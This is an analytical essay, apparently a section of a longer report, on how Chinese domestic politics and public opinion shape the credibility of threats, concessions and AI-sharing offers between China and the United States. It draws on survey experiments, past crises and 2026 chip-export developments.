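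People other than voters can remove a leader. Soviet officials removed Nikita Khrushchev in 1964 after winning over the KGB, the secret police, which he did not fully control. Nearly all the other top officials kept their jobs. Plotting is more dangerous in a dictatorship where one person runs the security services and hands out the best posts, and officials there may lose everything if their patron falls.

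Weeks compared these types of government using military disputes from 1946 to 1999. She estimated how likely a threatened country was to respond with military action of its own, which it should do more often if it doubts the threat. The chance was about 27% when a democracy or a single-party state made the threat, and 48% when a personal dictator did. Personal dictators may also get into different kinds of disputes, so audience costs might not explain the whole gap.

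China counted as a single-party state in those years, but Xi has since gathered much more power and purged many senior officials and generals. If he now resembles a personal dictator, few people could punish him for making an empty threat, so Americans would have less reason to believe his threats. It would also be easier for him than for an American president to agree to an unpopular deal over AI, and to abandon it later.

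### Using protests to send a message

Chinese leaders can also show foreign governments that they are under domestic pressure by allowing nationalist protests. Weiss (2013), in *Authoritarian Signaling, Mass Audiences, and Nationalist Protest in China*, argues that these protests are a credible signal because they are risky and hard to stop. A crowd protesting at the American embassy may turn on its own government and accuse it of weakness, so allowing the protest makes it harder for the government to give in.

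ChinaFile's *Powerful Patriots*, a summary of Weiss's later book, describes stopping a protest as a credible way to reassure another country, because the government risks angering its own people for the sake of cooperation.

Beijing has allowed some protests against the United States and prevented others. In 1999 it let crowds throw stones at the American embassy after American bombs hit China's embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. In 2001, after an American spy plane collided with a Chinese fighter and the Chinese pilot died, the authorities prevented large protests, and the American crew went home within two weeks.

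If Washington threatened a Chinese AI project, Beijing could allow protests outside American companies' offices to show that it would not stop the project. If it wanted a deal, it could break up the protests. An American president has no legal way to do the same.

The signal is weaker if foreigners think Beijing staged the anger. Asia Society's *Future Crises in the Indo-Pacific* notes that China often says popular nationalism limits its room for compromise, although the party has extensive means of controlling opinion.

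### How Chinese citizens judge empty threats

Li and Chen surveyed 5,375 Chinese adults online in 2014 and 2015. They repeated Tomz's American experiment with 3,261 of them, using a crisis in which one country invades another. The table shows how much more respondents disapproved of backing down than of staying out.

| What the government did before backing down | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
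| Made a verbal threat | 12 points | 16 points |
| Displayed military force | 7.5 points | 16 points |
| Used force without losing any soldiers | 6.8 points | 23 points |
| Used force and lost soldiers | 13 points | 32 points |

Chinese respondents disliked an empty threat almost as much as Americans did. But Americans became more critical as the crisis escalated, while Chinese respondents judged a government that lost soldiers before retreating no more harshly than one that had only made a threat. Li and Chen suggest that people partly reward the government for showing military strength. A Chinese leader who tried a limited cyberattack on an American AI project and then stopped might therefore lose less support than an American president who did the same to China.

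Party members punished the government by 6 points, compared with 11 for other people. This seems to count against the idea that insiders hold the leader to account, but the difference is small enough to be due to chance. Also, very few of the party's about 100 million members could help to remove Xi.

China's leaders seem to risk less public disapproval from vague threats than from explicit ones. *Authoritarian Audiences, Rhetoric, and Propaganda in International Crises* (Weiss and Dafoe, 2019) reports two survey experiments on China's territorial disputes. Citizens disapproved more of inaction after an explicit threat to use force, but they approved of vague, tough statements even when nothing followed. They also approved more of restraint when the government said it would lead to success later.

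Actual crises seem to fit this finding. *When and How China De-escalates in Crises* (Tønnesson, 2023) argues that over three decades China has tended to back down "amidst heavy rhetoric" when it risked a major conflict. Chinese leaders could therefore probably warn the United States of grave consequences for building superintelligence, then do nothing, and face little trouble at home. That would give American officials little reason to take such a warning seriously.

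### What makes it easier to back down

Weiss has also found that most of the Chinese public is hawkish. In the five surveys she reviewed, from 1998 to 2016, most people supported higher defence spending and even sending troops to retake disputed islands (Kelley 2019, *How hawkish is the Chinese public?*). Internet users, elites and younger people were more hawkish than others. But Weiss says support for sending troops would fall by about 20% if the question mentioned fighting. She also thinks a hawkish public may make the government more careful, because the government might be unable to meet the public's expectations.

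Leaders who want to retreat can choose how to explain it. Quek and Johnston (2017), in *Can China Back Down?*, presented Chinese respondents with a hypothetical conflict with Japan. In this 2015 experiment, four explanations made people approve more of a leader who made concessions:

- China would use economic sanctions instead of force.
- China is a peaceful country.
- A conflict would damage China's development.
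- China had accepted mediation by the United Nations.

Approval was lower when the leader backed down because of American military threats than when the leader gave no explanation, and it fell most among nationalists and hawks. Quek and Johnston conclude that American threats meant to force China to back down could make it harder for its leaders to do so.

This supports Kurizaki's case for private threats. A public threat could discourage China's leaders from pausing a project even if they already thought it was dangerous. A pause arranged through the United Nations might be much easier to defend in China, though probably not in the US Senate.

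Economic pressure may work differently. *Harnessing the Masses* (Yue 2021) surveyed Chinese internet users twice during Trump's first trade war, with 2,110 respondents in August 2018 and 1,398 in January 2019. Some read that China had given in to American demands and avoided new tariffs, while others read that it had stood firm and the tariffs had stayed.

People approved of standing firm because it made China look resolute, but approved less if they thought it hurt the economy. In August, economic losses affected approval less than a fifth as much as China's reputation did. By January, after the United States had imposed more tariffs, they affected it about half as much. Among people with a friendlier view of the United States, economic losses and reputation mattered about equally.

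So the public may slowly accept a retreat from a costly dispute. But MAIM would give Chinese leaders much less time for that than a trade war did, and a threat to attack data centres is closer to the military threats that backfired in Quek and Johnston's experiment.

### How far to trust the answers

Chinese survey respondents may not say what they think. *What We Know About Public Opinion in China* (Truex, 2025) lists two long-standing problems: finding representative samples and getting honest answers.

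Researchers can partly avoid the second problem with a *list experiment*. People in one group see a few harmless statements and say how many they agree with. People in another group see the same list plus a statement supporting the party. If the first group's average is 2.0 and the second's is 2.6, about 60% of people support the party, but nobody has had to reveal their own view. *Do Chinese Citizens Conceal Opposition to the CCP in Surveys?* reports that support was over 90% when researchers asked directly, but between 50% and 70% in list experiments.

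Some dispute that fear explains the high figures. Hickel's *Support for government in China* cites a 2022 study by Huang, Intawan and Nicholson that measured people's automatic associations with the government. It found levels of trust similar to those found by asking people for their opinions.

This problem affects experiments on empty threats less because they compare groups. If everyone overstates their approval by 25 points, the difference between the groups stays the same. But if people are most careful when the government has just embarrassed itself, the experiments understate the penalty for an empty threat. In Li and Chen's crisis experiment, 41% of respondents disapproved of what the government had done, so many were willing to criticise it, at least in a hypothetical crisis.

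Most of these surveys are also at least seven years old, and opinion can shift with events. *Russian Invasion of Ukraine and Chinese Public Support for War* describes experiments with 4,008 people in 2022 and 3,193 in 2023, in which the Russian invasion modestly increased support for using force, including against Taiwan. *Reducing Audience Costs from Backing Down or Backing In* reports a newer experiment by Han and Fu on how Chinese citizens react when leaders promise restraint and then escalate, which is closer to breaking a promise not to sabotage American AI.

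### Accepting a share from the United States

Chinese officials say they want AI's benefits to be shared. In October 2026 Foreign Minister Wang Yi told American visitors that the two countries should agree on rules so that AI serves "common prosperity", according to Xinhua. But China might not accept every American offer. A foreign ministry spokesperson said in September that AI talks were part of a relationship based on "respect, fairness, and reciprocity", and that the United Nations should be the main channel for governing AI (Beijing Review's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026)).

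An American programme that gave China older models with an off switch would not look very reciprocal, and it would contradict what the Chinese government tells its own people. When Americans accused Chinese companies of copying their AI, the foreign ministry replied that China's progress came from technological self-reliance, along with openness to cooperation (Xinhua). A leader who has said this for years would find it awkward to announce that Chinese hospitals now depended on American engineers. The Chinese public might object too. *Public opinion in China is hardening on America and Taiwan* quotes Nick Zeller, who worked on a recent survey, as saying that the public is "demanding a relationship of equals".

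China's treatment of Nvidia's chips shows what it will accept when it needs American technology. Beijing discouraged purchases of the H200 for months, then relaxed its position in July 2026. According to The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026), companies such as Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek could apply for permission if they said how many chips they wanted and why, and the total might be under 200,000. Analysts quoted in Feng's *Game-changer?* (2026) thought the government wanted to "temporarily ease the training bottleneck" while still aiming for self-sufficiency.

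*中, 알리바바·딥시크에 엔비디아 H200 구매 허용 추진* (권, 2026), a South Korean report, says that companies could use Nvidia's H200 chips only to train models and had to run finished models on Chinese chips. By August Beijing had approved the first deliveries, to ByteDance and Tencent. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that each company's American licence was thought to cover up to 100,000 chips, but most of them had to stay outside mainland China.

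These rules suggest that China would rather buy tools for building its own AI than rent finished AI from the United States. American legislators would probably prefer to rent it out, because the United States could then cut off access. Monitored access for Chinese hospitals could therefore be one of the hardest benefits for China's leaders to defend at home, even though it is one of the easiest to defend in Washington.

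An offer that came with a public threat would be even harder for Chinese leaders to accept. Suppose a president said that China could have American medical AI if it stopped its most advanced AI project, and that the United States would disable the project if it refused. Chinese leaders might privately like the terms, but accepting them would look like giving in to force. Washington would do better to keep any threat private and separate from the offer. It could also ask China for something Americans visibly needed, such as safety research, so that both sides gave and received.

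### If China led

China might instead reach very powerful AI first and have to decide whether to reassure the United States. Xi could send money or technology abroad without risking defeat in a vote, and censors could limit criticism. Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, already let anyone download the weights of many of their models. A US president could not easily order American companies to do the same.

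People in China still object to spending abroad. In 2018 Xi offered African countries $60 billion, much of it in loans and investment, and many Chinese internet users complained that the money should help poor people at home. The government evidently did not want this argument to spread. A month earlier, police had burst into the home of a retired professor, Sun Wenguang, while he was making a similar complaint in a live radio interview.

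Direct evidence on Chinese attitudes to sharing AI is lacking, but Li and Chen tested how people react when China breaks a promise to help others. In May 2015 they asked 2,114 people about a United Nations peacekeeping mission. Disapproval was 7 points higher if China promised troops and didn't send them than if it stayed out, and 10 points higher if it sent them and then withdrew them. Most of those who objected were worried about China's reputation. A few objected to China getting involved at all, and one listed unemployment, pollution and corruption as problems the government should solve first.

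These results suggest that Chinese citizens might want their government to keep a promise to share AI. But peacekeepers help countries in trouble, and a payment to the United States would look very different. Sharing 1% of China's roughly $20 trillion GDP would mean paying $200 billion a year. That is about $140 per Chinese person and nearly $600 per American, although the average American already has more than six times the average Chinese income. China's leaders would find it easier to offer Americans cheap access to Chinese AI, and American politicians would then have to decide whether to depend on it.

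A Chinese promise would also depend heavily on Xi. He was born in 1953 and has no obvious successor, and the next leader could cancel his commitments without a public debate. The policy wouldn't have to survive regular elections, but Americans would have little warning before it changed.

### What each public hears from the other side

Foreign governments also hear what leaders tell their own citizens. Commerce Secretary Lutnick was trying to reassure Americans when he said that chip sales would make Chinese developers dependent. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that some Chinese leaders found his remarks insulting, and that regulators responded by discouraging companies from buying the chips.

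The table gives some likely examples of the same problem.

| What a leader says at home | What the other public may hear |
|---|---|
| The president says China will get only old models that America can switch off | America wants to keep China weak and dependent |
| The president says American threats made China stop its project | Chinese leaders surrendered |
| Xi says America recognised China's strength and offered it a share | The president is paying tribute |
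| Xi says China will punish any attack on its data centres | China is preparing for war |

Leaders in either country can see calls for AI safety as a trick to help the other. According to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), Trump dismissed fears about AI as a conspiracy to help China win the race. Chinese leaders and state-backed media accused Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, of spreading fear to help the United States. Amodei had called for cooperation with China but also said it must not become the dominant AI power.

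Experiments suggest that this suspicion is deeply held. A study described on the University of Hong Kong's *Faculty members* page found that people in both countries tended to think in ways that contribute to a security dilemma, in which each side's attempts to protect itself frighten the other. Asking people to consider the other side's point of view helped less than scholars had assumed, and could backfire when people felt threatened.

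Public anger can also harden the other side's policy. *Chinese Nationalism, PRC Resolve, and Crisis Escalation* reports how experts across the Indo-Pacific viewed a crisis before and after Beijing issued a public threat, encouraged online outrage and allowed demonstrations. Afterwards, they thought China was more likely to use force and less likely to back down, but their policy preferences generally shifted against China's interests.

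Governments can reduce the problem by agreeing on what each will say. In September 2026 the White House and China's State Council described their new AI dialogue in almost the same words, though the White House called it the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and the State Council called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Asked about Trump's preferred name, China's foreign ministry said that it "respects the U.S. formulation", according to ChinaTechNews' *Beijing Respects U.S. Move to Rebrand Artificial Intelligence as 'Super Intelligence'* (2026).

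This worked because neither government had conceded much. If China stopped a major project and the United States paid for it, the two governments would find it harder to describe the deal in matching terms, because the president would want to stress what China had given up and Xi would want to stress what it had gained. Chinese censors could block some of the president's boasts, though Yue found that social media posts about the trade war differed considerably from official messages. American politicians would be free to quote Xi's version in Congress.
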